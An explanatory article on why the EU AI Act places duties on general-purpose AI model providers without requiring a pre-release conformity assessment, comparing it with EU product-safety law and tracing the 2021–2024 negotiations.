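# Why the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models after market placement rather than before

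## What the Act covers and what "before" and "after" release mean

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers products and services that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models that many of those products run on and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Under Chapter V, a company may release such a model in the EU without asking permission, but it must meet certain duties, several of which apply well before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate the company, fine it, or make it restrict or recall the model.

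Whether a step comes before or after release depends on a few legal terms, some of which are broader than in everyday use.

### Models and systems

*Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It does not separately define an AI model. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes models as components that developers typically build into systems. On a chatbot website, for example, the model is the language model that generates the answers, and the system is the whole website, including its interface and any filters and tools around the model. One company may supply both, or a bank may build its customer-service assistant on a model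 it rents from another company.

The Act sorts AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels of risk, from banned practices to minimal risk, and puts CV-sorting software in the high-risk level because of how employers use it. A model that can draft a contract, write code and tutor a pupil has no single use, so the Act classifies it by what it can do.

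The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, give an indicative one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use roughly that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A speech-transcription model trained with ten times as much computation does not qualify if transcription is all it does well, and a model trained with less than the threshold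 still qualifies if it is general. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### Provider and release

The provider is the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it under A's name, A is the provider.

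"Placing on the market" means the first making available of a model on the Union market. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. "Release" is the plain word for placing on the market. Two common cases show how it works:

- **API access.** A company keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another. The release takes place when the company first opens that channel on the Union market, although no copy of the model ever leaves its hands.
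- **Open-weight download.** A company uploads a model's weights, the numbers that training has set, to a public repository from which people in the Union can download them. The upload is the release. The company that built the model is the provider, and the host of the repository is not.

The European Commission also counts a model as released when a company offers it through a cloud service, a mobile app, a chatbot on a website, or a copy installed on a customer's own machines. A company can also release a model in the legal sense without selling access to it, by using it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

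A separate rule covers supply chains that start outside the EU. Suppose an American developer sells a model to an American software firm, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. On the Commission's reading, the sale of the product also places the model on the Union market, and the developer is the model's provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of its model in the Union, the software firm is the provider instead.

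A model has only one release, but developers usually keep changing it afterwards. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, the main training run that builds its general abilities. It treats anything the same provider does to the model from then on, before or after release, as part of the same model. "Before release" covers the period from the beginning of pre-training to the first supply in the Union. "After release" covers everything later, including further training that may make the model considerably more capable. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes as an indication of this a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

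### Two tiers of duties

Chapter V imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

| Models | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; give information to companies that build on the model; have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the EU before release, if based outside it |
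| Models with systemic risk, in addition | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack |

Providers of free and open-source models need not keep the documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must use a genuinely open licence, publish the weights and basic information about the model, and not charge for the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

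"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's examples include models that could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or large-scale cyberattacks, escape human control, or enable the strategic distortion of people's behaviour and beliefs.

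The class is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission has confirmed that it does not read the phrase as a fixed level of capability. A model that belonged to the class when its provider released it may be well behind the most advanced models a few years later.

In practice, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are easier to count than the capabilities are to measure. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation with numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the speed at which a machine performs them. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach it in eleven or twelve days. The total usually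 grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the quantity of its data.

The count of training computation is cumulative. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it includes pre-training, later fine-tuning and, in general, the computation used to generate private synthetic data for training, including data the provider later discarded. It excludes safety testing, because testing does not make the model more capable, and failed experiments that only gave the engineers information. Providers may choose their own method of estimation if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability. The threshold is accordingly only a presumption, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can also place a model in the stricter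 class by its own decision.

### Who acts, and since when

Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V. It does so through its AI Office. Under Article 3, the Office is a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may belong in the systemic-risk class. The alert can start the classification process, but the Commission decides whether the model belongs in that class.

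National authorities have a smaller role. They supervise most AI systems in their own countries and can ask the AI Office to request a model's documentation when they need it for that work. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office. With certain exceptions, the Office now has sole charge of systems whose maker, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also has sole charge of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

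Model providers have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, it could already decide which models belonged in the stricter class. It also expected any provider that was already training a model with systemic risk for later release to notify it within two weeks of the 2025 date. Help Net Security's article *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the Commission's enforcement powers as requesting technical documentation, evaluating models, demanding corrective steps, and imposing fines.

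Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle, which includes further training by the same provider, so an updated version of an old model keeps the later deadline.

The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product legislation. The Act requires someone to check high-risk systems before sale, so it is a little odd that the rules for them will take effect well after the rules on models.

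### A duty before release is not a decision before release

Two kinds of rule can apply to a product before it reaches the market, and discussions of the AI Act often confuse them. A prior duty requires the company to take steps such as testing the product, writing the documentation and informing the authority. A company that neglects the duty breaks the law and may face a fine, but one that fulfils it can release the product without waiting for the authority to respond. Where a prior decision is required, the company may not release the product until the authority or an appointed assessor has approved it or a fixed period has run out, however careful the company's own work has been.

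The Act does require prior approval for some uses of AI systems. A provider that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions must submit a plan to a market surveillance authority, the national body that oversees products on sale. According to the European Commission, the authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Where national law allows police forces to use live facial recognition in public places, they need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases, they may start using it first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

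Some of the high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises need an independent assessment before sale. The Digital Omnibus made the Office responsible for these assessments, which outside testing organisations carry out on the Commission's behalf. The Office also supervises general-purpose models but has no equivalent task for them. In Article 3, "conformity assessment", the Act's term for a check against its requirements, refers only to high-risk AI systems.

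The Act does, however, impose many duties on model providers before release. A provider from outside the EU must appoint its representative before release. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training has finished. It must also assess and reduce that model's systemic risks throughout the model's life, which on the Commission's reading starts with pre-training. The AI Office encourages providers to stay in informal contact with it during training, partly to avoid delaying release. The Commission may also formally decide before release whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which determines which duties the provider has. The provider still chooses whether and when to release a general-purpose model, because the Act doesn't require an official decision beforehand.

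## How EU product law lets goods be sold without official permission

A toymaker in the EU does not need a licence to sell a new toy. It must design the toy to meet legal safety requirements, check that it does, record the result and put the CE mark on the toy. It can then sell the toy in every member state, though public authorities may test it later and order it off the market. Much the same procedure applies to lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment, drones and many other goods. EU legislators used it as the template for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

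The template is the New Legislative Framework. Under it, the manufacturer shows before sale that a product meets the law, and authorities police the market afterwards. The main official handbook is the European Commission's *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the guide is not binding but calls it an important tool for authorities and companies.

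### The problem the framework solved

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators wrote the technical details of products into law. The European Commission calls this the Old Approach and attributes it to a lack of confidence in companies' rigour on health and safety. In some sectors, such as measuring instruments, public authorities also issued the certificates of conformity. Until 1986 the member states had to agree unanimously on each of these laws, which made legislating very slow. Meanwhile, each country could keep writing its own rules, so a product that met one country's rules might fail another's.

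A 1983 directive tried to prevent new trade barriers. It required governments to notify the Commission and one another of their draft technical rules, then wait three months before adopting them, or six if there was an objection. This was a standstill obligation, a rule that forbids a notified step until a deadline has passed or the authority has cleared it. The obligation applied only to governments, so it did not restrict companies that wanted to sell products.

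In 1979, the Court of Justice ruled on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with too little alcohol to be sold under German rules. The Court held that goods lawfully sold in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A country could keep them out only to pursue a legitimate public interest, and only by proportionate means. The European Commission reasoned that EU product laws could therefore be limited to essential requirements, because only those could justify a ban. But the judgment gave national authorities no reason to trust foreign products they could not vouch for.

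In its "New Approach" resolution of 7 May 1985, the Council built a legislative method on that judgment. EU law would set only the essential requirements, and standards organisations would work out the technical details. Products that followed the standards would be presumed to comply with the law, but manufacturers would be free to comply in other ways.

The negotiators of the first laws under this method soon found that requirements and standards did not create enough trust between countries, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added the "Global Approach", a common set of procedures for checking products before sale. The EU went on to adopt some 27 directives using elements of the New Approach, compared with about 700 traditional directives on industrial products, but each of the newer directives covered a type of hazard across a whole industry.

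By the late 1990s the Commission had begun to review how well the system worked, and the review found problems with consistency between the laws, the supervision of testing bodies and the policing of the market. On 9 July 2008 the Parliament and the Council adopted two measures in response:

- Regulation 765/2008 created a legal basis for accreditation, the official check that a testing body is competent. It also consolidated the meaning of the CE marking and set rules for market surveillance, the policing of products on sale.
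- Decision 768/2008/EC supplied model provisions for future product laws, including definitions, assessment procedures and the duties of manufacturers, importers and distributors. It has no direct legal effect. The EU institutions committed themselves to using its provisions as systematically as possible and to justifying any departure.

On 16 July 2021, Regulation 2019/1020 replaced the earlier market surveillance rules. It covers 70 EU product laws and gives authorities better tools against unsafe goods sold online.

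The European Commission regards market surveillance as the most important change in the 2008 reform. Earlier legislation focused on the requirements a product had to meet when it was first sold. The reform put equal weight on enforcement over the product's whole life.

### How a toy reaches the shop

In the EU, a wooden toy lorry for children under three must comply with the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation will replace in August 2030. One of the directive's essential requirements is that toys for this age group, and any parts that come off them, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The directive does not prescribe the size of the wheels or the type of glue. As the European Commission explains, essential requirements define the result, or the hazard that the manufacturer must deal with, and leave the technical solution open. Legislators therefore do not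 have to amend the law whenever materials or production methods change.

The manufacturer starts with a risk analysis, in which it has to identify all the risks the lorry may pose, such as wheels coming off, toxic paint or splintering wood. It then has to work out which requirements apply and record in the technical documentation how it has dealt with each risk.

For the details, the manufacturer will probably turn to a harmonised standard, a European standard drawn up at the Commission's request by one of three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In one test from EN 71, the main series of toy standards, a loose part fails if it fits entirely inside a small cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat. Once the Commission has published the reference of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that applies it gets the presumption of conformity for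 the requirements the standard covers. If the toy lorry has an unusual feature that creates a hazard the standard does not cover, the manufacturer must find and deal with that hazard itself.

The toy then undergoes a conformity assessment. The Toy Safety Directive lets the manufacturer carry out this assessment itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement. Otherwise, it must submit a sample of the toy to an outside testing body.

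The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the toy's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the toy. The marking is the manufacturer's own claim that the toy meets EU law, though shoppers easily mistake it for an official seal of approval. The toy can now go on sale without the manufacturer having sent its file to any authority, but the manufacturer must keep the file for ten years in case one asks for it.

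### When an outside body must check first

For riskier goods, the manufacturer's own check is not enough. From 1989 onwards the EU developed assessment procedures called "modules", and the legislator chooses among them for each sector. The European Commission describes a scale that runs from the manufacturer's internal control of production, for simple products or those without serious risks, to full quality assurance combined with an examination of the design, for severe risks or complex technology. Some modules require tests of the product and others an assessment of the manufacturer's quality system, since certifying every unit of a mass-produced article makes little sense.

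Notified bodies carry out the outside checks. They are independent organisations that a member state has found competent and has notified to the Commission, a process unrelated to the notification of an AI model. A pacemaker manufacturer, for example, needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell its products. The framework can therefore block a product before sale, though usually through a body that is not a government agency.

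The Commission compares the system to a chain in which one weak link puts the rest at risk. The quality of a product depends on the quality of its testing, which depends on the competence of the testing bodies, which depends on accreditation. All of these depend on market surveillance.

### What authorities do after sale

If the toy lorry's wheels start coming off, the national market surveillance authority can demand the technical file, test samples of the toy, and order the manufacturer to correct the fault. It can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which brings back lorries families have already bought. An EU-wide alert system passes warnings about dangerous products to other countries. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work, the authority can require a website to delete the listing or display a warning. If the website refuses, the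 authority can order internet companies to restrict access to the site.

Importers have duties too. One that sells the lorry under its own name, or modifies it, takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

Manufacturers can also be sued over defective products. Under the product liability directive of 1985, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. The European Commission connects this liability directly with self-assessment, because authorities could more easily accept a manufacturer's own declaration if the manufacturer had to pay for defects.

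### Medicines and cars: where permission is necessary

EU law still requires official permission before some products can be sold. Under Regulation 726/2004, companies need an EU-wide marketing authorisation to sell certain medicines, including those made by biotechnology and new cancer treatments. The company submits the results of its laboratory and clinical studies to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's scientific committee weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks and gives an opinion, and the Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation. Most other medicines need an authorisation from a national agency.

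Vehicles also need permission, but it covers a type of vehicle rather than each car. Under Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, and technical services carry out tests on vehicles that represent the type. If the authority grants approval, the other member states must accept it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate with each car confirming that it matches the approved type. The European Commission says the car industry still uses this older method because of international traditions and agreements that the EU cannot change alone.

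| Product | Who checks before sale | What opens the way to sale |
|---|---|---|
| Toy lorry made fully to harmonised standards | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's declaration and CE marking |
| Pacemaker | The manufacturer and a notified body | The notified body's certificate, followed by the declaration and CE marking |
| New type of car | Technical services and a national approval authority | The authority's approval of the type |
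| New cancer medicine | The European Medicines Agency | The Commission's marketing authorisation |

Products that have official permission still need checks after they go on sale. In 2015, American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen's type-approved diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during those tests. After that scandal, the EU adopted Regulation 2018/858, which lets the Commission test approved cars and fine their manufacturers.

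### How the AI Act applies the template

The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety legislation. Under Recital 9 of the Act, its rules on placing high-risk AI systems on the market should be consistent with the two measures of 2008 and with Regulation 2019/1020.

High-risk systems either belong to products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, or are stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and policing. Both groups must meet the same essential requirements. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give clear instructions to the organisations that use the system. It must also make human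 oversight possible and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The question of who checks these things has three different answers.

Under Article 43(2), providers of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems, those in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, use internal control. These systems are used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, checks its own quality system, examines its own technical documentation and confirms that the software matches the documentation. The provider of a tool that helps police estimate whether a suspect will reoffend does the same, and no notified body takes part in either case.

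Biometric systems are the only area in Annex III where a notified body may be involved. They include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by their bodily features or infer their emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied the standards only in part. The Toy Safety Directive works in much the same way. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so a public authority checks the system before use.

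When AI is part of a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Suppose a toymaker adds software to a ride-on lorry. If the software only saves battery power, the Digital Omnibus confirms that it is not a safety component. Software that stops the lorry before it hits a wall is a safety component, because its failure could injure a child. It is high-risk if the product law also requires an outside assessment of the toy.

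Even then, a notified body does not always have to take part, according to recital 20 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product using harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies already working under these product laws can assess the AI parts too if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

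Cars stay under their type-approval law, which is to add corresponding AI requirements over time. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same category. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The remaining steps resemble those for the toy. Article 47 requires the provider to draw up an EU declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years. Article 48 requires the CE marking, in digital form if the provider supplies the system only digitally. Unlike the toymaker, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems must also register themselves and the system in an EU database before release, under Article 49. They don't have to wait for approval or any other reply after registering. The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after any substantial change to the system.

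### What the Digital Omnibus added to Article 75

The new Article 75(1e), published on EUR-Lex, makes the AI Office responsible for some of these assessments before sale. The assessments and tests must verify that a system complies with the Act and may go on the market. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, and it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

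This role covers only systems that the AI Office supervises and for which Article 43 requires an outside assessment.

The AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with several exceptions. These include systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide in their regulated roles. Of the remaining systems, essentially only biometric ones may need an outside assessment. The exceptions do not apply to systems within very large online platforms and search engines, but biometric systems are the most likely to need an outside assessment there too.

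Suppose an AI company trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build a tool that infers shoppers' emotions from their faces. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the company will need a conformity assessment under the Commission's responsibility before selling the tool if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist for it. The company can release the model itself without a conformity assessment, because legislators did not require one for models.

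### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics attacked this choice of template as soon as the Commission published its draft in April 2021. The law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards organisations. The draft described appropriate human oversight and acceptable risk in general terms, and somebody would have to decide what those terms meant in practice. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with long experience of electrical and mechanical safety but little of fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send experts to their committees, but most civil society groups cannot, and the European Parliament has no veto over the result.

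Their other main objection was that nearly all providers of stand-alone systems would assess their own systems, and that even biometric systems could avoid outside assessment once harmonised standards existed. The draft also gave people harmed by an AI system no right to complain to the authorities.

Legislators met the last objection in part. As Smuha reports, people and organisations can lodge a complaint if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The legislators kept the Commission's plan for self-assessment. In recital 125 of the Act, they reasoned that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety but stand-alone AI systems posed different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should stay limited at least at first. The Commission can later extend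 outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council may block.

Defenders can also point to the European Commission's position that standards never replace the legal requirements, and that a company which follows them remains fully responsible for assessing its product's risks. This is a fair answer to the objection that private bodies write the law, but a weaker one to the objection about expertise, because a small company that buys or sells recruitment software will in practice treat the standard as the rule.

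Events since then have supported the critics' concern about the system's dependence on standards. Recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* cites the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It is still unclear whether self-assessment protects people well enough, because no provider has yet had to carry one out under the Act.

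The European Commission regards the New Approach as suitable only for products that are similar enough for common requirements to apply and whose hazards are suitable for standardisation. Toys meet these conditions easily. Recruitment software is a harder case, but it at least has a known purpose, so someone can write a test for it.

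## Why models were given no conformity assessment

A language model has no known purpose of that kind, and the Act does not require anyone to assess its conformity before release. It doesn't even require an equivalent of internal control, the check that makers of recruitment software carry out on their own products. Product law explains why a model needs no licence, since toys don't need one either, but not why it needs no assessment, which toymakers have to complete. The main negotiating texts give no reason, but they show what checks on models each institution wanted and when.

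### From the first proposal to Article 28b

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, applied pre-market checks to finished AI systems. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions (2021), high-risk systems could enter the market only after a conformity assessment, and whether a system was high-risk depended partly on its intended purpose. Model developers had only a general duty to cooperate. In a recital, the Commission asked suppliers of pre-trained models, software tools and data to help system providers comply.

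Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers. The Commission expected companies building high-risk systems to get the information they needed from their suppliers. A firm that built recruitment software on another company's model would have assessed the software, and nobody would have assessed the model separately.

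The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, were the first to take up general-purpose AI. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months. In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the draft. The following year the French presidency extended some of the high-risk obligations to it, and the Czech presidency turned this into the Council's negotiating position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022.

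The Council's position included a new Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to them too, according to the covering note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Commission would first have to consult, assess the likely impact and adopt an implementing act, a secondary rule over which the member states' governments would keep the final say. An assessment before sale could have come with the high-risk requirements, most probably by the provider itself. But Kutterer points out that a developer could have avoided the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

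OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only days before the ministers met, and by January 2023 the chatbot had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it had time to respond. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a text with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", a common name at the time for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The duties fell on the companies that provided such models, not on those that used them, as the law firm Sidley noted in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

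Article 28b would have required providers to "ensure compliance even before a foundation model is made available on the market", according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. Providers would have had to design, test and analyse the model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Fieldfisher thought that if the May 2023 draft had already been law, companies would probably have had to take models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 off the market immediately.

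The Parliament's Article 28b would have placed demanding duties on providers before they put a model on the market, but it did not require a notified body's certificate or an official's approval. The provider would have chosen the experts and decided for itself whether the model complied.

### The dispute and the deal of late 2023

The Commission, the Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text in meetings known as trilogues. Euractiv (2023) reported on 10 November that the whole law was at risk because France, with support from Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models.

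On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They opposed what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works and what it can and cannot do. It might include the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests.

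The developer would have written the card, and the paper did not tie the card's publication to the model's release. An AI governance body "could check" how developers applied the cards, and rival companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, and the EU could introduce them only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and only after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong.

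The Parliament had insisted on binding rules in the law itself. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, had already raised the possibility of leaving the matter to a future AI body and implementing acts, but called this "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv reported that an unnamed parliamentary official called the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy "a declaration of war". ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, urged the three governments not to bow to the technology industry and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one.

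The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out a compromise that Spain, which then held the Council presidency, put forward on 28 November. The presidency accepted the Parliament's idea of regulating models directly, but described the obligations as "very limited" and proposed codes of practice as the main way to show compliance. Every provider would have to evaluate its own model and document the results. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A model would be classed as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

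The draft contained many of the main elements of today's Chapter V, including notification within two weeks, designation by the Commission and an AI Office to oversee providers. It gave no outside assessor a role before release. The presidency argued that national market surveillance worked well for AI systems but that models needed more centralised oversight.

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. After considering training thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, they settled on 10^25, which brought more models into the stricter class. They also required model evaluations only for that class, although every provider still had to document its testing. The November draft started the two-week notification period when a model met the criteria. A later draft, available online as Algolia's *Article 52b*, also allowed the period to start as soon as it became known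 that the model would meet them.

One part of the deal resembles an approval procedure. Kutterer read a leaked draft as requiring providers of models with systemic risk to show other means of compliance "for Commission approval" if they did not follow an approved code. The final Act uses the word "assessment" instead, and does not require providers to wait for the result before releasing a model.

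The Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024. Most of the final requirements for model developers are disclosures to authorities or to companies building on the model, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), which classifies each requirement. Only the summary of training data has to be public.

The Parliament's article, the three governments' paper and the Spanish compromise were all drafted without a conformity assessment for models, so the negotiators did not remove one at the last minute. An assessment would more likely have come from the Council's earlier plan to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose *systems*. The November compromise kept part of that plan, for systems that customers could use directly in a high-risk setting, but the final Act does not include it.

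### No purpose to assess and no standard to apply

One common explanation is that a model has too many possible purposes for anyone to assess it against an intended one. Someone checking a toy lorry, by contrast, knows that a small child will play with it. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, concludes that the product safety approach cannot apply to foundation models without a defined purpose.

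France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument during the negotiations, writing that the risks lay in how AI systems were applied rather than in the technology itself. The employers' federation BusinessEurope had already complained that the Council's broad rules for general-purpose systems defied the logic of a risk-based law. Both objections were to regulation in general, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the same thinking led legislators to leave out the conformity assessment.

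The high-risk procedure would indeed fit models badly, because an assessor could not decide whether a language model was accurate enough without knowing whether it would draft emails or advise doctors. But legislators could have designed a different procedure. Article 28b listed duties that developers would have had to meet however their customers used the model. Chapter V requires developers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests and protect the models against cyberattack. An outside body could check whether developers had met such duties without knowing every future use of a model.

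A second explanation is that there were no harmonised standards for models. The record supports this more directly. The three governments objected to untested norms, and the December deal let providers rely on codes of practice until a standard was available. There was also little agreement on what such a standard should measure. Kutterer found no common method for defining systemic risk in the technology sector, and noted that even well-known benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models, had problems of cost and access to data. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act made this uncertainty permanent by turning systemic risk into a flexible legal category.

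An assessor needs a clear requirement to pass or fail a product, so the lack of standards in 2023 was a serious practical obstacle. Yet when a biometric system has no standards or common specifications to follow, the Act requires a notified body to assess it. For models, legislators dealt with the same gap by relying on a code of practice and the provider's own evidence.

The lack of standards also cannot explain why the Act permanently exempts models from conformity assessment. Once a harmonised standard for models exists, providers that follow it will be presumed to conform, but they still won't have to undergo an assessment. If legislators had only been waiting for standards, they could have required assessments to begin once the standards were available.

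### Models that change after release

Developers keep training and modifying their models, and customers find unplanned uses for them, so a certificate issued at release could soon be out of date. The Spanish presidency clearly had this in mind, because its draft defined a model with systemic risk partly as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development and release". The final Act does not include that phrase.

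Some facts that matter for regulation are also available only after a model's release. World Commerce Review's *Adapting the EU AI Act to deal with generative AI* gives the number of downloads, use in other services and revenue as examples. An official judging a model's reach before release would have to rely on forecasts.

This is a good reason to give the Commission powers after release, but a weaker reason to require no check beforehand. Medicines can have side effects that did not appear in trials, yet EU law requires authorisation before sale as well as monitoring afterwards. Uncertainty about what a model can do might even be a reason for more testing before release, when the developer can still withhold the model.

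Reassessing a model after every change would be expensive. If a developer updated its model every few weeks, needing a new certificate each time might delay all its updates, including safety improvements. Legislators could have limited this by requiring a new assessment only after major changes, as they did for high-risk systems. The record documents the negotiators' concern about unknown outputs, but it is an inference that this concern led them to require no assessment.

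### The EU's powers and Europe's developers

The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Smuha explains that one motive for the Act was to prevent member states from adopting conflicting AI laws. Recital 3 also links uniform rules to free movement and Article 114.

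Article 114 allows the EU to require checks or permission before sale. It is the basis for the vehicle type-approval law described earlier and for the AI Act's own conformity assessments, so it doesn't explain why models and high-risk systems have different procedures. It does help explain why the Act promotes a single market, and it may also be a reason the Act took the form of product law, as some scholars believe.

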